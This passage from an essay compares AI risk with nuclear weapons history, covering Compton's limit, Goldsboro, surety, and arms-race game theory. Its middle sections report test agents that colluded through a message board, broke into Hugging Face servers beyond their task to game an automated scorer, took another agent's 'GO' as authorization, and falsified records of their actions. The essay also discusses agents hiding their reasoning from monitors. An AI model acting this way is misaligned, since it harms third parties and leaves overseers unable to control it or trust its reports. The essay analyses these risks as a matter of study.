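Compton may well have named a limit in 1942, when the answer was still open, but whichever number he gave, probably no one calculated a probability to compare with it. The later calculation in LA-602 produced a ratio of energies, and a ratio of 1.6 can't be turned into a chance of disaster without further assumptions about how wrong the physics might be. When Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, repeated Compton's figure in 1975, Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. Compton's account also reached the public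 second-hand, 14 years after the test.

Physics can't determine whether the limit was an acceptable risk to take to get the bomb before Germany did. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million amounts to an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives, before counting anyone who would have been born later. Nobody asked those 2.3 billion people whether they accepted the risk.

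Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, with a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Most people would refuse, and the passengers in the taxi at least have that choice.

### Castle Bravo and the chance of a mistake

In 1946 the Nobel prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater bomb test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but warned that "even the best human intellect" lacks the imagination to foresee what happens far into new territory. He was wrong about the sea, but eight years later American bomb designers made the kind of mistake he had warned about.

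On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. As Restricted Data recounts, the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, when its designers had expected about 6. They had assumed that only the lighter of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would react.

According to an explanation quoted in *Lithium fission energy* (Sitaker, 2016), the designers wrongly expected lithium-7, which made up 60% of the lithium, to absorb a neutron and then decay over a few seconds, long after the explosion had finished. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 apart almost at once, producing helium, another neutron and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses very easily. The lithium-7 that the designers had discounted was therefore fuel. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an article from the time, reports that radioactivity from the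 test poisoned several hundred people.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord considers the two episodes together and writes that the physicists got one of two major calculations about thermonuclear reactions right and the other wrong. He doesn't conclude that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was 50%, but he thinks this record is too poor to stake humanity's future on.

With two colleagues, Ord had earlier set out the general point in a 2010 paper, *Probing the Improbable*. When a calculation says that a disaster is extremely unlikely, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the calculation is flawed:

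total risk = (chance it is sound × risk if sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if flawed)

Even if the calculated risk is zero, the calculation may contain a serious error. If the chance of such an error is one in 1,000, and the chance of disaster given the error is one in 100 (both numbers are invented), the total risk is ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit.

Ord's pairing of LA-602 with Bravo is a little unfair. The Bravo designers were trying to predict the actual yield, so an error could go either way. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to show that ignition couldn't happen even on assumptions much worse than they believed, which left room for many mistakes. Bethe gave independent support for their conclusion by pointing out that stars contain the same elements as air and water, at far higher temperatures, and burn them extremely slowly. Still, both calculations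 relied on a list of the reactions that mattered, and Bravo shows that experts can leave an important one off. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at Trinity than they would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller was exaggerating the earlier doubt to make his new certainty sound stronger.

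### Tegmark's Compton constant

In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to make a similar calculation before they release a superhuman system. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark said companies had to calculate the percentage, and that saying "we feel good about it" wasn't enough. He hoped that agreement on a figure among several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. His own calculation gave a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

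Other estimates are much lower. Tegmark had written in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023) that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. Katja Grace, whose argument about trading with ants appears above, later led a larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, gave 0.38%.

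| Who | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2025 | Existential threat from a highly advanced AI | 90% |
| Hinton, 2025 | AI takes over | 10–20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

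The highest figure is more than 200 times the lowest, partly because the questions differed. Tegmark assumes that someone builds the system, while the forecasters also had to consider whether anyone would. People could lose control and survive, so a high estimate for losing control is compatible with a low estimate for extinction. The surveys are also several years old, and AI has advanced a lot since. But most of the disagreement is real. In the tournament, the experts and the superforecasters answered the same question and still differed by a factor of eight.

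The disagreement hardly matters to someone who accepts Compton's limit of three in a million, because even 0.38% is more than 1,000 times higher. The 0.38% covers every AI system built this century, whereas Compton was deciding about one test, but dividing it among a few hundred releases would still leave each release above the limit.

### What a calculation for AI would need

The bomb project's physicists showed that ignition would fail even on exaggerated assumptions. They hadn't measured nitrogen fusion, but they could set an upper limit on the danger because they knew how much energy each fusion could release and that two nuclei can't fuse more often than they collide. This was arguably better than calculating a probability, though the name "Compton constant" suggests that the project calculated one and that AI companies should do the same.

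AI researchers know of no comparable limit on the harm that a given increase in ability could do, and they don't know how many ways a system could get around its safeguards. An AI system, unlike nitrogen, may also behave differently when it is being tested. An estimate such as Tegmark's 90% therefore depends on assumptions about how a future system will behave and how people will supervise it. The survey answers and Hinton's figure are personal judgements. If several companies agreed on a number, as Tegmark hopes, they might only be agreeing on a guess, and each would have a commercial reason to guess low.

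There was also only one first atomic test, while AI companies release one model after another. This should help, since developers can study each model before building a more capable one, and they have already seen AI agents break out of their tests without causing a global catastrophe. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recommends treating the bomb's history as a traveller's account of "a nearby land", and this is one way that history differs from AI development. But the difference is limited, because physicists also went on to test improved bombs. Bethe wrote in 1946 that they would have to consider the question again in detail before any such test. Bravo was one of those later tests, and it followed many successful explosions.

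The risk also accumulates over a series of releases. If each of 50 releases carried an independent 1% chance of an irreversible disaster (another invented number), the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40%. With a three-in-a-million chance per release, it would be 0.015%.

Tegmark takes the missing calculation as a reason to wait. On this view, the developer has to show that a system is safe, as Compton expected of the bomb project. This is persuasive for a system that could plausibly take control, because the loss would be total and permanent. Waiting would delay benefits such as medical discoveries, and it might never end, because there is no theory of how to do the calculation. But Compton was prepared to risk losing the war to Hitler rather than go ahead without evidence that the bomb was safe to test.

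Sceptics can take it as a sign that the risk isn't yet well defined. The physicists of 1942 could name the reaction they feared, so they could look for what would stop it, but nobody can yet specify the AI system whose chance of escape the Compton constant is supposed to measure. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argues that AI companies are not very close to building a system that could threaten humanity, and that researchers should focus mostly on more urgent problems. But it accepts that protective measures will become necessary as AI approaches human-level general intelligence.

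The sceptics are right that current percentage estimates of the risk mean little, but that includes the low estimates, so developers can't use this point to argue that the risk is negligible. Developers could instead follow LA-602's method and show, before each release, that the model couldn't escape control even if it were considerably more capable and less cooperative than they believe. This may be fairly easy for a weak model, because there are many things it clearly can't do. The argument gets harder to make with each improvement, and nobody yet knows how to make it for superhuman AI.

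## Keeping a weapon secure and keeping an AI agent under control

Governments have guarded nuclear weapons for about eighty years, and none has ever gone off by accident. A bomb has no aims, so to keep one under control, a government has to control the people who might use it and the machinery that might misfire. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other computers. It can look for a way past its guards, so guarding a superhuman AI like a nuclear weapon may not be enough, even if the two are equally dangerous.

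The nuclear record is relevant to premise 5, that people could not catch and undo a serious failure, because it gives some idea of how well careful organizations control something that never tries to escape.

### Always and never

According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's nuclear weapons handbook, an American weapon must always detonate on its target when the president has authorized it, and never at any other time. Insiders call this the "always/never rule". "Surety" is the official term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control, so that they don't explode by accident, get stolen or go off without authority.

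The two halves of the rule conflict, because a device that prevents an accidental explosion can also prevent an intended one. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, wrote in 1959 of finding "a point of balance" between safety and a quick, reliable response. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes his letter.

The military has custody of a nuclear weapon for most of its life and guards it with dedicated forces. Anyone who works near one without an escort must pass security, medical and personal checks, which continue for as long as they have the job. Under the two-person rule, at least two screened people must be present whenever anyone is with a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Many weapons also have a coded lock, called a permissive action link,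 that prevents anyone from arming them without the right code. Some can destroy their own essential parts if they detect tampering.

Other safeguards deal with accidents. In a modern American warhead, a barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that trigger the explosion. A signal can get through only by passing two switches called stronglinks, each of which opens only for its own pattern of long and short pulses. Designers choose patterns that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. One of the patterns isn't stored in the warhead, so a person has to enter it. The weapon also can't explode without fragile parts called weaklinks, which are placed near the stronglinks. A fire hot enough to damage the stronglinks will destroy the weaklinks first.

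The department requires the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. For 4,000 weapons, the limit for normal conditions adds up to four in a million. Arthur Compton said he would have accepted a similar risk at the first atomic test, although his figure was for the end of the world and this limit is for a single explosion.

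### Goldsboro, 1961

In the early 1960s the US Air Force kept B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons in the air around the clock. On 24 January 1961 one of them broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. Each had an explosive yield of about 4 megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The first step in arming these bombs was to pull out a pin, which the crew did from the cockpit. As the plane twisted apart, it pulled the pin from one of the bombs, which then behaved as though the crew had dropped it on purpose. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 review that gives the sequence. The bomb's internal power came on, its pressure switches registered the fall, its parachute opened, its timer ran and its batteries started. When it hit the ground, it sent the signal to fire. One switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit was still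 set to "safe", and the bomb didn't explode.

The other bomb fell without a parachute, so its timer never started its high-voltage battery. The impact turned its safety switch to "armed". The same part had kept the bomb with the parachute from exploding. But the impact also damaged the contacts inside the switch, which the bomb needed to explode, and the National Security Archive concludes that this bomb was not close to detonating.

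Parker Jones of Sandia National Laboratories, who analysed the accident, wrote that the bomb was not safe enough for these flights. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), he found that one of the four safety mechanisms had no effect in the air and that the break-up of the plane had defeated two more, which left only the switch. In an internal film that Wellerstein quotes, Sandia's engineers say that switches of this type had operated by accident in about thirty other incidents. They add that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed", and others that every switch but one had operated. Both descriptions are accurate, and people disagree about AI incidents in much the same way.

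Officials had been very confident before the Goldsboro accident. In 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". Officials were slow to act after the accident. The flights ended only after a B-52 crashed in Greenland in January 1968, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found that they couldn't calculate how unsafe the weapons were in some kinds of accident. Senior officials decided that because no weapon had exploded, it was acceptable to do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually.

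The lack of a nuclear explosion in past accidents is weak evidence that the risk was very low. The US government's official list has 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting through all 32 without one (0.91³² ≈ 0.05). In several of them the bomb had no nuclear core, so fewer than 32 tested the safeguards. The record can't show that the risk per accident was anywhere near as low as one in a million. Anyone who believes that figure for today's weapons has to rely on their design.

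### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

A government can also lose control of its weapons by firing them in response to an attack that isn't happening. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that received signals from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with the United States were very bad. Petrov had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and reported a false alarm.

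He reasoned that a real American attack would start with hundreds of missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radar also showed no missiles. He later said he had been only about 50% sure. Investigators found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

It is unclear how close this came to nuclear war. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for the radar to confirm an attack before launching. But for those few minutes, his judgement was the only protection against a false report. Petrov said later that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he thought another officer might have passed the alarm on as real. Coded locks and two-person rules prevent people from acting without orders, but they would not have helped if the order had been based on a mistake.

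### Can well-run organizations prevent accidents?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American records of nuclear near misses to compare two theories about accidents. Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley had studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They found that organizations can run dangerous technology with remarkably few accidents if their leaders put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued instead that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, because their parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresees and too quickly for anyone to step in.

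Nuclear weapons were a hard test for Perrow's theory, because governments take great care of them and none had exploded by accident. But Sagan found so many near misses that he largely sided with Perrow. He also argued that backups can cause accidents. The B-52 that crashed in Greenland in 1968 had been watching the American missile-warning radar at Thule, so that if the radar went silent, commanders could find out whether the base had been destroyed. If the plane had hit the base and one of its bombs had gone off, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the plane at the same moment, as they would have in a Soviet attack.

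La Porte replied that his group had never claimed such organizations were free of accidents, only that some did much better than one would expect. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how well organizations learn from accidents. The flights continued for seven years after Goldsboro, which supports Sagan. La Porte's side can point to the better safety devices engineers developed after the accidents of the 1960s.

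That kind of learning took decades, and it worked partly because bombs stay the same while people study them. Companies replace their AI models within months, so a lesson about one model may not apply to the next.

### Gibbons on custody and launch authority

In a September 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, concludes that surety appears to be "a much easier task" for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI. One of her reasons is that governments lock their weapons away, while AI companies make money by getting their models to as many users as possible. Theft of the models is a further problem. She also expects AI systems to get better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in whatever contains them.

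This second reason would still apply if a company never released its model. Nuclear weapons have to be protected against accidents such as lightning strikes, which don't search for the pattern that opens a stronglink, and against opponents who plan, such as thieves and disloyal officers. The military tests its guards against such opponents with mock attacks. But these opponents are people, and they get no help from the bomb. A company that holds a capable AI agent may have to treat the agent itself as an opponent, which makes its job more like running a prison. Prisoners occasionally escape from guards who are about as intelligent as they are, and guarding superhuman AI would be harder.

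Gibbons also compares the people who make decisions about nuclear weapons and AI. The US president alone can order a nuclear strike. The heads of AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people if criminals or terrorists misuse them. But voters choose the president, Congress can remove him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while company heads answer to investors. Gibbons wants oversight and rules that apply to every company, and she notes that Amodei has called for the government to be able to stop risky releases.

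She is right that company heads have no democratic mandate, but the checks on the president are weaker than they look. Impeachment takes at least weeks and a launch takes minutes, so in practice only officers who refused the order could stop it. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, whereas nobody can recall a missile. Control over releases wouldn't have prevented the best-documented AI incident of 2026, because OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

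### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be used that way, which the test's developers hadn't realized. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

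The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote it after six days at OpenAI. They found that agents, mostly ones with impossible tasks, had started leaving messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained passwords and some private data.

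The investigators don't think the agents set out to harm Hugging Face. Many agents had already worked out their hidden text by a shortcut, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how this scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on agents trying to look up solutions. On either account, they were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had found the text, so the attack gained them nothing. Breaking into Hugging Face didn't solve the impossible tasks, although Gibbons writes that the task turned out to be "not impossible after all".

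METR found that the agents understood the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help with the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began quickly joined in.

Some agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Another stopped because it had no permission to harm real systems, but when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the agent that had stopped treated this as authorization and carried on. Under the two-person rule, the second person is supposed to restrain the first, which works only if the second is willing to object and doesn't share the first one's faults. Copies of the same model have had the same training, so using one to check another provides less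 protection than two independently screened people. Warhead designers avoid a similar problem by giving the two stronglinks different patterns.

Some agents also falsified the records of what they had done. METR found clear signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. In these cases, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and didn't mention fooling people. The findings are limited because OpenAI chose the period and agreed the questions in advance, and because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

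OpenAI's response had problems that Sagan would recognize. In late May, a team there had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Their repairs happened to erase the board, and within days the agents had made a new one. OpenAI noticed the intrusion only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems. By then the agents had also taken over part of OpenAI's own research network.

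### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think bombs are simpler

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that any AI smarter than people would be far harder to manage than a bomb or a nuclear power plant. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, an online supplement to their book, lists ten differences between nuclear weapons and such an AI. Several are about the weapon itself, which doesn't make plans, copy itself or improve itself. Its owner doesn't have to worry that it will outsmart the scientists and decide "it would rather not be owned". Others are about people's attitudes to nuclear war. Nearly everyone agrees it would be terrible, and leaders know it could kill their own families.

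They also write that engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a nuclear weapon will be before they build it. This slightly overstates the engineers' accuracy, since the Castle Bravo bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. But the designers could then correct their calculations, and a bomb has no ability to resist such corrections. People can also learn from an exploded reactor and build the next one better, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity will have only one chance to get superhuman AI right.

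Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AI has two advantages over a nuclear reactor. Developers can ask AI systems to help make AI safe, which they can't do with a reactor. They could also choose in detail how an AI thinks, if they understood what they were doing, whereas engineers have to accept the physics of a reactor. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect either advantage to matter much. They think an AI would have to be both very capable and already trustworthy before it could help with the hardest part, since people have no good way to check its answers. They also think no developer is close to understanding AI well enough to design one in detail.

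They may be right about superhuman AI, but for weaker systems the first advantage is already useful. The investigators at OpenAI used AI to search transcripts they could never have read themselves in six days, though the AI made mistakes. Whether this kind of help can keep up as the systems improve depends on whether people can tell when the AI helping them is wrong.

### AI as a tool

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool rather than a potential rival, and that people can stay in control of it without any scientific breakthrough. Engineers already limit what a program can access, monitor what it does and build in automatic cut-offs, and Narayanan and Kapoor think companies should do the same with AI. In their view, the danger depends less on how intelligent a system is than on how much power people give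 it.

Much of what happened in July fits this view. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security consultancy IANS, emphasizes gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' reasoning but hadn't used it on these tests. The company says the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In later experiments, running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

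The Anthropic incidents also seem to fit. Jagannathan's *Why AI should worry us more than nukes* (2026) mentions that the company's Claude models left their test areas and got into the live systems of three outside organizations. The tests had been set up incorrectly, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Early reports described the agents as just completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He was probably right about that, but METR's later findings don't fit the description of agents just completing a task. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and they kept going when they knew their actions were out of bounds. An ordinary program wouldn't leave a badly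 secured test environment on its own, even if the company ignored warnings.

The tool view therefore explains how the agents managed to reach Hugging Face better than it explains why they tried. OpenAI thinks they tried partly because of their training. Cheating of this kind became more common while OpenAI was training a model that contributed to the one mainly responsible, and the training then rewarded it. This supports premise 3, because the agents ended up pursuing something that nobody at OpenAI wanted. But developers can also look for this fault and try to correct it, and OpenAI now plans to reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible. That plan involves a tension like the one in the always/never rule, because an agent that gives up more readily will sometimes give up on a task it could have finished.

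Ordinary security measures would probably have stopped these agents, so the incident is poor evidence for premise 2. The agents were fast and numerous but not far more capable than people. They got in one another's way, misjudged the scorer and lost access when Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. People also caught this serious failure and limited the damage, which counts against the strongest version of premise 5, that the first serious failure will be the last.

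This is much weaker evidence about whether the same measures would work on superhuman AI. OpenAI's monitoring software reads the reasoning that agents write down as they work. These agents wrote openly about cheating, and METR found that they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning even while they falsified records of their actions. A more capable system might realize that people read its reasoning, which would give it a motive to hide its plans. The investigators also didn't examine whether these agents would have been willing to do something much more harmful.

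OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators agrees and adds that it "might be the last one we get". That is a guess about future systems that the attack can't confirm. Goldsboro was also a clear warning, but the Air Force kept flying armed bombers for seven more years. OpenAI responded much faster, pausing some of its training within weeks, but it has much less time before the next model.

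## The arms race comparison: why developers build what they fear

Even after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and its main competitors are still trying to build more capable AI. According to premise 4, this will continue even if developers believe that superhuman AI could take control away from people. People usually explain this by saying that each developer fears its rivals more than the technology, and compare it to the nuclear arms race.

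In an arms race, rivals build up weapons because of what the others have or might soon have. It can begin without anyone wanting it. A state that arms for protection frightens its neighbours, who can't be sure the weapons are only for defence. When they arm too, the first state is no safer and has less money. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

### Better us than them

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use numbers to illustrate the argument for racing, although they reject its conclusion. Suppose the US government is about to build superhuman AI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. The government also sees a 20% chance that China will build such a system if the United States holds back. China would then either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage, and the US government considers these outcomes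 equally bad. It therefore builds the system, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than a 20% chance.

The argument is hard to dismiss because nobody in this example is stupid or unaware of the danger. But it depends on treating defeat as no better than extinction. If the government thought defeat was only 40% as bad, and China as likely as the United States to lose control, holding back would be about as bad as a 9% chance of extinction (0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.09), slightly better than the 10% chance from going ahead. The argument also treats the 20% as fixed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so an American project could help create the threat meant to justify it.

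In Washington, people making this argument often cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI with general human abilities (quoted by Katzke and Futerman). Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reports that the Department of Energy, which inherited the wartime bomb laboratories, later posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN".

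### Scorpions in a bottle and a room full of gasoline

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (September 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth looked for Cold War images that fit the AI race. The oldest is Robert Oppenheimer's 1953 comparison of the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other "but only at the risk of his own life". Kluth paired this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

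Building nuclear weapons can have this structure. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which a bomb costs a state 1, and a state with the only bomb can take 2 from its rival. If only one state builds, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. Each state does better by building whether or not its rival builds, so both build and pay for bombs that gain them nothing.

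The scorpions, by contrast, already have their stings and are deciding whether to use them. If one scorpion expects the other not to attack, it has no reason to attack and risk dying. So Oppenheimer's image doesn't explain why anyone would build a dangerous technology, which is what premise 4 is about.

Kluth thinks another image may suit AI better. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, since both would burn, but each can behave in a way that makes an accidental fire more likely. Kluth connects this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, they crash. He thinks this is close to the situation in AI, where companies have already built agents that attack other systems on their own.

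Chicken gives weaker support to premise 4 than the prisoner's dilemma does. A developer who learns that its rival will certainly race has one more reason to race in a prisoner's dilemma, but a reason to give way in chicken. A public promise to win therefore makes sense in chicken, because it may convince the other side to give way. But if both sides make the promise and neither believes the other, they can crash.

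### One game at three levels of risk

The developers may be playing any of these games, depending on how dangerous they think the technology is. Suppose two developers each decide whether to race or hold back, with invented payoffs. If both hold back, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 3. Each racer also adds a chance q of a catastrophe that lowers each developer's payoff by 100, and we treat the total chance as 2q if both race.

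If the rival holds back, racing is worth 10 − 100q and holding back is worth 4, so racing is better if q is below 6%. If the rival races, racing is worth 3 − 200q and holding back is worth −100q, so racing is better only if q is below 3%.

| q | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Race 9, hold back 4 | Race 1, hold back −1 | Always race |
| 4% | Race 6, hold back 4 | Race −5, hold back −4 | Do the opposite of the rival |
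| 8% | Race 2, hold back 4 | Race −13, hold back −8 | Always hold back |

Below 3%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 1%, for example, both developers race and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each. Between 3% and 6%, the game is chicken, and above 6% there is no dilemma.

People who disagree about whether AI developers can stop may therefore really be disagreeing about q. If we read the earlier estimates of catastrophe, from 0.38% to 90%, as values of q, they fall in every range except the middle one, though none of them measured the risk that one developer adds.

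Each developer's choice depends on what it believes q to be. Suppose one developer thinks q is 8% and the other thinks it is 1%. The first holds back and the second races, even if the first is right. So a race doesn't require every developer to be reckless, because one confident developer can create most of the danger. That developer may also attract people who share its confidence, while those who are worried leave.

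### When holding back depends on trust

The example assumes that a second racer adds danger. The LessWrong post assumes that the first superhuman system will prevent any later one from mattering, so only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. With the same payoffs, two racers then create a total risk of q instead of 2q. Against a rival that races, racing is now worth 3 − 100q and holding back is worth −100q, so racing is always better. Against a rival that holds back, the threshold is still 6%.

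Below 6% this is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 6% it is a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, but either can leave to catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag if the other will stay and the rabbit if the other will leave. Kluth would like the United States and China to play this game, and the LessWrong post argues that they may already be playing it.

The post compares each outcome with a world in which nobody builds superhuman AI. If winning is better than that world by W and a catastrophe is worse by D, being the only builder stops being worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% for someone who thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have both put the risk at 10% or more, so the author concludes that an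 agreement should be possible by the companies' own estimates. But one commenter points out that a leader who hopes superhuman AI will save them from dying of old age might value winning far more. For a leader who considers W and D equal, the threshold is 50%.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion about states and call the game a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. They infer that even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough.

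That inference depends heavily on the payoffs. In the stag hunt version of the example above, with q at 8%, a developer needs to be 60% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If it also thinks being left behind would be as bad as the catastrophe, a loss of 100, the game is still a stag hunt, but the developer needs to be about 98% sure.

This helps to explain why researchers who all assume a shared catastrophe reach such different results. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that including the shared danger could create conditions for cooperation. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the danger is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. But in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe is, because coming second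 is so bad for them. Fear of defeat makes even a small doubt about whether a rival is keeping an agreement enough to wreck it, though it gives a developer no reason to break an agreement that it knows its rival is keeping.

### Cutting corners on safety

So far each developer has only chosen whether to race. In practice it also decides how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of that choice with four quantities:

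- n is the number of teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- e is enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

A team's score is its skill c minus its safety level s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team can gain at most one point by dropping every precaution, so skill matters more than skimping on safety when μ is large. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others do.

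When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose a safety level of s = μ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams, or complete safety if that exceeds 1. If there are five teams, μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%.

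The formulas for the other cases give these chances of disaster, again with μ at 2 and maximum enmity:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each has more rivals to beat. This doesn't hold when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

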